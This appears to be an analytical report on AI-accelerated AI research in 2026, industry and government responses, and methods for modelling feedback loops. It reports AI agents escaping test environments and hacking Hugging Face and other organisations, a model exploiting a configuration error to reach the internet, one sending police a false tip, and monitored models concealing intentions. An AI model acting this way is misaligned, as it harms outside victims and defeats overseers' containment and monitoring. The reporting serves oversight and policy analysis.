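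More saved changes could also mean that developers were cutting their work into smaller pieces. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) checked for this at a company that had publicly set its developers a target of doubling their output. It counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they join the shared code. Developers doubled their number of pull requests only after about nine months with the AI tool. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so they were not splitting their work to meet the target. They did work slightly more. They were active about one more day a month, and 11% of their activity was outside office hours, up from 7%.

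The effect can be very small across whole populations of programmers. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States but raised code contributions by only 3.6%. The data predate the autonomous agents of 2026, so the figure is probably out of date, but it shows that the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to total output.

### What Anthropic reports about itself

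According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In March, the median estimate among 130 of its research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

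These figures are all self-reported, and people judge their own productivity badly. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

The eightfold rise in code is evidence about bottlenecks. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. If coding took no time, they could spend all their time on the other work, but they would produce only twice as much code. An eightfold rise would be possible only if the other work had taken up no more than an eighth of their time. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, makes a similar argument, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Either the other work was never a strict bottleneck, or engineers now produce a lot of code that adds little.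 Anthropic's own examples suggest that some of the code does add little, since they include clean-up jobs that staff had put off for years.

In September the company published a broader measure built from internal records such as Slack messages. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. Using the 26% as the *p* in Amdahl's law would require knowing how long that work used to take and how much faster it now goes.

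Claude can also run experiments, but how much it achieves depends heavily on how much room for improvement is left. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. METR set a harder test, using a project in which people had already made 82 improvements to the training of a small language model and made it 33 times as fast. The Decoder reports that six AI models, each starting from a recent record with up to $10,000 to spend, added only small gains. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps with the apple harvest by quickly picking the low-hanging fruit. A second robot of the same height adds very little.

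### An outside estimate of the pace

METR's November estimate is better evidence because it measures how fast the models improved. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate for well-specified tasks was that progress was about twice as fast, and it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

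METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though with much less confidence. Anthropic's estimates had been lower, at 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 and at least 1.5 in the one for Opus 5.5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

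If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, it made progress about 1.8 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, AI could have done this by speeding up just under half of the work twelvefold, or two thirds of it threefold. Better coding tools would add almost nothing more in the first case, but could still raise the overall speedup to threefold in the second. We therefore can't tell from the overall pace how tight the bottleneck is.

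Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. The index could also exaggerate the change, because its tasks are easy to verify and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

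### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

Better algorithms produce better models, which help researchers find better algorithms. Some people call any such loop recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for an AI system that builds its successor without human help. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this dispute over the term by asking whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, which is a much stronger condition than a doubling in the pace of progress because it requires progress to keep speeding up even if staff and computing power stopped growing.

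Whether it holds depends on three numbers multiplied together:

- The return to research is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1.
- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5, which means that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch index.
- The response of research effort to capability is the proportional gain in effort from one more index point. There is almost no direct evidence on it.

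The acceleration is self-sustaining if the product exceeds 1. Each index point would have to raise research effort by about 15% to reach that threshold, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is roughly 1.

To see how close Anthropic was, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and came out when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. They spread the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring over those 16 points, which gives about 9% a point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). They think fourfold is very likely too high, so the true figure is probably below 9%. Even at 9%, each improvement would lead to a further improvement only about 56% as large (the loop gain), so the acceleration would fade unless staff and computing power kept growing.

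This conclusion is fragile because it depends on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress that range from threefold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7%, so a gain of 9% would exceed it. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note about the work, METR (2026) called the calibration "very loose" and said that a long and rapid acceleration could not be ruled out.

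The loop is probably getting stronger. In October, staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model reported twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, this doubling would pass the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than about five points higher than Mythos 5. METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into these informal polls and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

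### Will the bottlenecks give way?

Someone who expects rapid acceleration can accept Amdahl's law and reply that the slow part keeps shrinking. In the 100-hour project, suppose that half of the remaining 20 hours are spent reviewing code. If AI took over the review completely, the maximum speed-up would rise from fivefold to tenfold. AI could then start designing experiments. The simulated cyberattacks showed that a more capable model can remove a bottleneck without any other change, and the same might happen here.

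The clearest case is human review, which Anthropic says became a bottleneck as its engineers produced more code. It says an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. In a test on past code, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Anthropic's website. That would make human review easier but could not yet replace it.

People can also remove the bottleneck by skipping review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. For developers who run fleets of AI agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Other AI-written changes were also reviewed less often than changes with no sign of AI use, but that gap disappears when every contributor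 counts equally, so a few very productive people may account for it. Skipping review would speed up research, but a company that does so is less likely to notice what its AI systems have done.

The evidence on designing experiments is mixed. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. In another test, when Anthropic knew the researcher had gone in the wrong direction, Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time. When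 the researcher had chosen well, Anthropic's models did better only about 20% of the time.

AI will probably ease the computing-power bottleneck more slowly. It could help to design better chips, and the money it earns can buy more of them, but factories, data centres and power lines take time to build. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. METR nevertheless saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation.

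Progress could also speed up in some fields and not in others. AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Gains in those fields may be enough for AI to keep speeding up AI development, even without much progress on problems whose answers are harder to check. This is only partly reassuring about risk, because it is also easy to check whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked.

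Better measurements could show whether the bottlenecks are easing. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking how much of a company's research spending goes on capital rather than people. OpenAI has published a similar measure, a chart reproduced by Willison (2026) in which its median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. This spending shows how much researchers use AI, but a company could spend heavily and still be held back by a shortage of chips.

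An experiment would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option they suggest is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice as much of either or both. In the formula above, doubling one input adds about 21% to output if the elasticity is 0.25 and about 46% if it is 2. Repeating either study with each new model would show whether labour was becoming a better substitute for computing power. If the bottlenecks persist, staff will keep reporting larger personal gains while the models improve at about the same pace. If the bottlenecks are easing, each additional index point should raise research output by more than the one before.

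## How did AI companies, governments and the public react to one another in 2026?

Both kinds of feedback loop seem to have been at work in 2026. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause even if rivals did not, expecting them to press ahead whatever it did. From July, break-ins by AI agents led OpenAI, and apparently Anthropic, to pause some training anyway. OpenAI cited the break-ins as a reason for its pauses, but the evidence that they also influenced governments is mostly that governments acted afterwards. Nearly every response was voluntary, and many took weeks or months.

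### Anthropic drops a promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, matched levels of capability with the safeguards they would require. It implied that the company would stop developing and releasing models if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic hoped other developers would copy the policy, creating a reinforcing loop in which each company's commitments strengthened the others'. Anthropic (2026) recalled that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that 11 companies had done so by early 2026.

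The same loop can run in reverse. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the implied promise to pause. The policy attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which everyone would be safer if all developers took precautions, but a developer that acts alone falls behind. If a careful developer paused, the least careful would set the pace. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

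Competition wasn't Anthropic's only reason for weakening its promises. It also found that tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it described the political climate as hostile to regulation. It conceded that the situation it feared, in which it paused and others didn't, had "not yet arisen", so it was reacting partly to a forecast of what its rivals would do. A feedback loop driven by forecasts can move quickly, because a company may weaken its promises before any rival has acted.

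Anthropic's old promise was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, had already thought a pause unlikely. They point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent ones. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards. The new version kept the existing protections and added regular public reports on risk. Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if every close competitor can show strong safety measures that Anthropic can't yet match. The second commitment doesn't apply if even one close competitor can't show such measures.

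The loop would be complete only if rivals weakened their promises because Anthropic had weakened its own, as Williams and Freund worried they would. OpenAI's behaviour offers little support for this. Business Standard's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* notes that OpenAI had greatly sped up its vetting of new models as competition grew, but this happened over several years, so it was not a response to Anthropic's change. In August OpenAI stopped some work on its Astra model because its own policy required stronger safeguards, the kind of rule Anthropic had found unworkable. The 2026 evidence for this half of the loop is therefore weaker than the evidence for the other half.

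### The attack on Hugging Face

On 11 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but didn't know whose it was. OpenAI asked Hugging Face that day whether it had been affected, according to the dates Willison collected in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI didn't realise until 20 July that its own models were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

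The first accounts greatly understated the attack. Investigators from METR found that about 700 agents had taken part over six days, instead of one or two, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR published its review on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own detailed report. Executives at other AI companies were demanding more details by 24 July, according to Fortune (2026). But OpenAI (2026) had already promised a report in its first statement on 21 July, so their pressure can at most have affected its timing or contents.

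On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. The timing suggests that OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to check its own records or to publish what it found, but doesn't prove either.

OpenAI's restraint is much better documented. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on some of its latest models for two weeks. In this form of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned run of this kind. Mia Glaese, its head of research, said the measures were meant "to prevent something like Hugging Face from happening again", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. This is a balancing loop, in which an incident led the company to restrain its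 own training, and the company itself gave that as the reason.

The attack was only one cause of OpenAI's slowdown. On 7 August the company had concluded that Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, so its own rules would have required stronger safeguards even without the attack on Hugging Face. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety, ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) reports. That reason applies to both the attack and the conclusion about Astra.

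In a post on 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into other organisations during cyber evaluations. The halt closely matches that failure, which is somewhat better evidence that the break-ins prompted it than the fact that it came after them.

More than 1,000 technology workers also signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. The AFP report published by ARY News says the incidents at both companies prompted the petition, but this explanation comes from a journalist, not a signatory. Of the two, only OpenAI's attack could have prompted it, because the petition appeared before Anthropic disclosed its breaches.

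### September brings more restraint

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The essay followed the summer's incidents, but they were not the only reason for it, since Amodei was also worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

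Anthropic committed itself to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. This is a reinforcing loop that favours safety, since Altman's talk of matching Anthropic clearly shows that its commitment prompted his. Admitting evaluators doesn't require a company to slow down, so it loses little if its rivals refuse. That helps reconcile Anthropic's commitment with its argument in February against acting alone, which the commitment seems to contradict.

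OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models because, it said, one of them had exploited a configuration error and briefly gained limited access to the internet. The company barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models before restarting. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which puts the start at 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which is probably a mistake, since other reports also give the 20th.

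On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Press reports, rather than a public statement by OpenAI, attributed the decision to internal tests in which the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. If they are right, the decision was a balancing response to a test result and did not depend on an outsider first suffering a break-in.

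### Washington and Beijing

The investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, was probably not a response to the July attack. Axios reported that the investigation was under way before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. It can look like a response because the public learned of it afterwards, on 30 September, when Axios published Walker (2026), *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed.

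The attack may still have influenced the FTC. Two weeks later, the agency subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. In September its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had suggested that developers should be liable for harm when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone, as The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports. Such liability would give even companies that aren't inclined to be cautious a financial reason to test carefully.

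On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a safety accord that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

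The link between the accord and the summer's incidents is an inference, but the accord's later milestones make it plausible. On 3 December officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by the end of the year each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". That phrase closely fits the July attack. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

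The same government was also pushing for faster AI development. In October Trump created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to keep the United States ahead in AI, as iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports. Ferguson also sits on it, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, so his two roles let him help both to restrain the companies and to speed them up.

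In late September the US and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted the talks to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The last aim suggests that the summer's events had some influence, but Bessent did not name the attack as a cause.

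In November Bessent said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from their meeting mentions the agreement. The United States continued to restrict China's access to advanced chips, and Trump said he opposed any global regulation that would control or stifle the technology. The dialogue may lower the danger of a misread incident without slowing the race.

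In an AP-NORC poll cited by CBS News, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A single poll can't show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind. After Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay on 22 November about the danger of losing control of AI, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari shared it and asked how many more such warnings lawmakers needed. She called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development, but Trump had already rejected calls for a slowdown.

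### How long the responses took

A balancing loop protects people only if it works faster than the harm grows. The table measures several delays.

| Event | Response | Days between them |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent reaches Australian Medicare files, 18 June | The Australian government learns of it, 10 September | 84 |
| Agents attack Hugging Face, from 11 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, 16 July | 5 |
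| The same attack | OpenAI realises that its models were responsible, 20 July | 9 |
| The same attack | OpenAI announces a training pause, 18 August | 38 |
| The same attack | METR and OpenAI publish detailed reports, 26 August | 46 |
| The same attack | Six companies sign the White House accord, 29 September | 80 |
| The same attack | Minimum controls under the accord fall due, 31 January 2027 | 204 |
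| A model gains internet access, 20 September | OpenAI pauses training, 20 September | 0 |

These delays have different causes. In July OpenAI needed nine days to work out what had happened and only one more to say so publicly, so slow detection was the bottleneck. The 84 days in the Medicare case combine the time OpenAI took to notice with the time it took to tell the government. Better monitoring would help OpenAI notice sooner, but getting it to tell the government sooner would require a reporting deadline.

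OpenAI acted sooner than the 38-day figure suggests. It would not tell Reuters when the August pause began, but the pause lasted two weeks and had ended by 18 August, so it must have started by 4 August, at most 24 days after the attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* reports that OpenAI had also shut down its testing systems earlier to assess the damage.

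By September OpenAI was reacting much faster. In August it had set a target of raising an alarm within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and of pausing the activity if staff could not show in that time that a serious alarm was false. Monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing power that the monitored work requires, which gives a company in a race a reason to cut it back once public attention moves on. Monitoring can also miss concerning activity, since a model with information that its reasoning is being monitored can learn to conceal its intentions.

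Announcements did not speed up in the same way. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders could not know that the pause was over.

### Did the restraint work?

Solid evidence supports the favourable reading. OpenAI gave up training time twice and delayed at least one product, which set it back somewhat against its competitors. It brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine the July attack. When a model got out again in September, OpenAI described the incident as contained and immediately stopped its most capable models. Before resuming, it had teams of agents look for ways out of its strengthened environments and repaired the weaknesses they found. No law required most of this. The threshold for Astra and the decision on GPT-6.1 also suggest that test results can lead a company to hold back before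 anyone outside it gets hurt.

The less favourable reading is that incidents led to restraint only when they became public, and most did not. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and most of these cases never made the news. It identified the organisations through a review begun after the Hugging Face attack, which it connected to its own models only after the victim had gone public. OpenAI might have made that connection anyway, because on 19 July it was already investigating signs of an attack inside its own network. But the visible attack in July led to a great deal of public restraint, whereas the Medicare incident in June had led to none at the time. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, expects the same pattern in military AI. He told VOA that deadly mistakes would recur until a catastrophe "forces everyone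 to reconsider".

The pauses were also short, at two weeks and 11 days, and OpenAI restarted its postponed large training run on 28 August. METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up, based partly on evidence from after Anthropic's own pause. In October Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites, and one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, according to Engadget. These cases show that the measures hadn't solved the problem, but they don't prove that the measures failed, because a rise in reported incidents can partly reflect better monitoring.

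On balance, the evidence suggests that a balancing loop exists but is weak. The companies corrected specific faults, and OpenAI did so faster the second time. There is much less evidence that the incidents changed how fast the industry was moving. The accord's deadlines may show whether restraint can last after public attention fades, but the companies can meet them by setting up controls, without slowing down.

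Some security specialists would say that this account overstates AI's role. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity veteran, called the July attack a control failure, because a model that could do what the agents did was not fully contained. On this view, the remedy is to isolate tests better, and a pause in training helps only by giving engineers time to do so. Much of the record fits this view, since configuration errors also lay behind Anthropic's breaches and OpenAI's September incident. Reuters found that before the attack OpenAI often ran several fast evaluations at once, producing more data than its employees could keep up with. If competition explains the hurry, the AI race helped cause the accidents that later slowed it, though Reuters does not draw that conclusion.

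Williams is probably right about the immediate cause, but how much isolation is enough depends on what the model can do. In OpenAI's own exercise, agents escaped by finding and exploiting previously unknown software flaws, and in October METR and Redwood reported several more weaknesses in the company's systems. A test environment that would contain this year's model may not contain next year's. If the incidents were ordinary lapses, they should become rare once companies adopt proper isolation. If growing capability is part of the cause, they will return with stronger models, even at companies that have fixed every weakness they know of.

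## How can feedback between capabilities, access, governance and society be modelled?

Several established methods can represent feedback, and the simplest needs only one number. But the methods that estimate the probability and dollar cost of AI harms mostly leave out feedback loops, and the main published model of AI governance that includes them has no measured values. For now, feedback models are better at showing what could happen, and what someone would need to measure, than at forecasting.

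### Loop gain

Criminals who make money from cyberattacks can spend some of it on further attacks. If 100 extra attacks pay for 50 more, those 50 pay for another 25, and so on, the total comes to 200. The loop gain, *g*, is the share of each change that comes back after one trip round the loop, here 0.5. The total effect, as a multiple of the first change, is:

1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *g*)

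| Loop gain | Total effect | Effect after five trips round the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times the first change | 2.0 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times | 3.7 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times | 4.7 times |
| 1 | No limit | 6 times |

Small errors in the estimated gain matter a great deal when the gain is close to 1. Estimating 0.8 when the true figure is 0.9 halves the predicted eventual effect. The mistake is hard to see in early data, because after five trips the two loops have produced fairly similar effects. If the gain is above 1, each round is bigger than the last, and growth continues until something outside the formula stops it, such as a shortage of victims.

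A balancing loop has a negative gain. With a gain of −0.5, the 100 extra attacks provoke defences that prevent 50, the defenders then relax a little, and the total settles at about 67. When two loops act on the same quantity at the same speed, their gains add up. Adding a balancing loop of −0.3 to a reinforcing loop of 0.8 therefore gives a combined gain of 0.5, which reduces the total effect from five times the initial change to twice. Even a weak response can greatly reduce the total effect if the loop it opposes is strong.

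By this formula, the earlier estimate of a 56% loop gain for AI research would make the total improvement about 2.3 times the first one. Cunningham and colleagues derived that estimate from a figure they thought too generous.

### Delay

The formula doesn't account for time. Suppose officials begin writing rules for AI models that can do two hours of a skilled person's work without help, and the rules take twelve months to come into force. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every four months, it will double three times before then. The rules will then apply to models that can do 16 hours of work, eight times as much as the officials had in mind. If the rules took six months instead, models would be able to do 2.8 times as much.

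The figure of eight measures how out of date the rules are, not how much the risk has grown. An attack that takes an hour might already have succeeded 80% of the time, and that rate can't rise eightfold. An attack that takes ten hours might have gone from almost impossible to fairly easy, which is far more than an eightfold increase. If an attack depends on practical laboratory skill, its chance of success may hardly have changed. Defenders will also have had a year with the better models, and developers may have restricted who can use them. Estimating the change in risk therefore requires a causal pathway for each harm.

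### From a diagram to a simulation

A causal loop diagram is the usual way to start. The modeller writes down the quantities that matter and joins them with arrows. An arrow gets a plus sign if the two quantities move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. For example:

- More capable AI brings in more revenue (+), which buys more computing power (+), which makes AI more capable (+).
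- More capable AI causes more incidents (+), which lead to stricter rules (+), which slow the growth of capability (−).

A loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs and balancing if it has an odd number. The revenue loop has none, so it is reinforcing, while the incident loop has one, so it is balancing.

Researchers can diagram feedback between AI agents before anything has gone wrong. Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* describes Agentology, a graphical language from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems. One type of diagram shows how AI agents, people and their surroundings are connected, and another shows how their behaviour changes over time. The researchers used the diagrams to trace recurring patterns. In one, agents learn from one another's output until the quality of information falls across the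 whole system, even though each agent may be working as designed.

But a diagram can't show which loop is stronger or faster. In the example above, the diagram would look the same whether rules slowed AI within weeks or after a decade.

System dynamics, which Forrester developed in the 1950s, adds this information by turning every arrow into an equation. The modeller decides which quantities are stocks, writes a rule for each flow in and out, sets the delays, and runs the model month by month on a computer.

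A small simulation shows why the delays matter. In it, a regulator tries to keep AI incidents at a level the public will accept. Each month the regulator tightens the rules enough to prevent half of the excess, or relaxes them at the same rate if incidents are below that level. One month the number jumps to 100 above the accepted level. The table shows the excess in later months, depending on how old the regulator's figures are.

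| Month | Current figures | Figures two months old | Figures three months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 13 | 50 | 100 |
| 6 | 2 | −75 | −50 |
| 9 | 0 | −13 | −125 |
| 12 | 0 | 56 | 13 |
| 15 | 0 | −9 | 150 |

If the regulator acts on current figures, the problem soon disappears. If the figures are two months old, the regulator keeps tightening after the problem has gone, then relaxes for too long, and the resulting swings gradually die out. If they are three months old, the swings grow, even though the regulator is just as strict. A balancing loop can therefore make a system unstable if it responds strongly to old information. A regulator with slow reporting would do better to make smaller adjustments or get the reports sooner.

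No real regulator follows such a simple rule, but the example shows that the method can represent loops, delays, backlogs and limits together, which a fault tree can't. However, the method requires a number for every arrow, even where there are few cases to learn from, as with the arrow from incidents to stricter rules. It also usually treats a whole group, such as "AI companies", as one average member.

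### When companies differ

A model based on the average company can miss how one company's decision spreads to the others. Suppose ten AI companies are each deciding whether to skip a slow safety test. One will skip it whatever the others do, another will if at least one rival does, a third if at least two do, and so on up to the last, which will skip it only if all nine others have. Once the first company skips the test, the second does too, then the third, until all ten have skipped it.

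If the company willing to follow a single rival becomes slightly more careful and waits for two, the cascade stops after the first company. On average, a company now waits for 4.6 rivals instead of 4.5, a difference that a model of the average company would almost certainly not capture. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used the same arithmetic in 1978 to explain how one crowd can riot while a nearly identical crowd stays calm.

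In an agent-based simulation, the modeller gives each company, regulator or user its own rules of behaviour, lets them react to one another, and runs the program many times with different starting conditions. An "agent" in this method is any simulated decision-maker, whether or not it represents an AI system. Agent-based simulation suits AI competition because there are only a few leading developers and they differ. It also suits large numbers of AI agents that share a resource. For example, if every household's AI agent waits for cheap electricity before charging a car, the cars may all start charging at once and create a new peak in demand.

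The weakness is that the modeller has to invent most of the rules, and different plausible rules can produce almost any result. Published policies provide some evidence, such as Anthropic's promise to delay a model if its close competitors are all safer, which resembles the rules in the example. But companies may not follow their policies under pressure, and they rarely reveal what would make them break one.

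### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each arrow shows how one uncertain fact affects the probability of another. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using these networks to estimate how likely AI is to push cyber risk past a level society would find intolerable. Its main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to get passwords, money or access to a computer.

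The paper cites an experiment in which AI researched its targets and wrote phishing emails to them without human help. Of the targets, 54% clicked the link, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected about 97% of phishing emails with no false alarms. These figures are enough to build a small network in which the chance of a click depends on whether the attacker uses AI and whether the target has an AI filter.

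| | Target has no AI filter | Target has an AI filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary email | 12% | 0.3% |
| AI-written email | 54% | 1.5% |

The right-hand column is based on the assumptions that the filter misses the same share of both kinds of email and that the emails it misses are as persuasive as those it catches. If half of attackers use AI, the overall chance of a click is about 27% when 20% of targets have the filter and about 7% when 80% have it.

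Analysts can also use the network to reason backwards from effects to causes. If someone has clicked, there is an 82% chance that the attacker used AI. Analysts can update the estimates in the same way when they get other evidence, including test results, incident reports and expert opinion. The phishing figures come from models that are now old, and attackers would try to get past the filter, so the percentages are only illustrative. The example still shows how the effect of one capability can depend on who else is using it.

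In reality, companies often buy a filter after an employee has clicked on something, so clicks and filters affect each other. An ordinary Bayesian network can't include this loop because its calculations start from facts that have no causes inside the network and work outwards, and a loop has no such starting point. Jackson and colleagues note that this makes standard networks less suitable for systems whose parts keep affecting one another.

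The usual way to model feedback in a network that cannot contain loops is to divide time into steps. January's clicks affect February's filters, which affect February's clicks, so no arrow points back in time. Suppose the share of targets with a filter rises each month by half of the previous month's click rate. The share goes from 20% to 33% and then 44%, while the click rate falls from 27% to 22% and then 19%. This is a balancing loop, because clicks lead to more filters, which reduce clicks.

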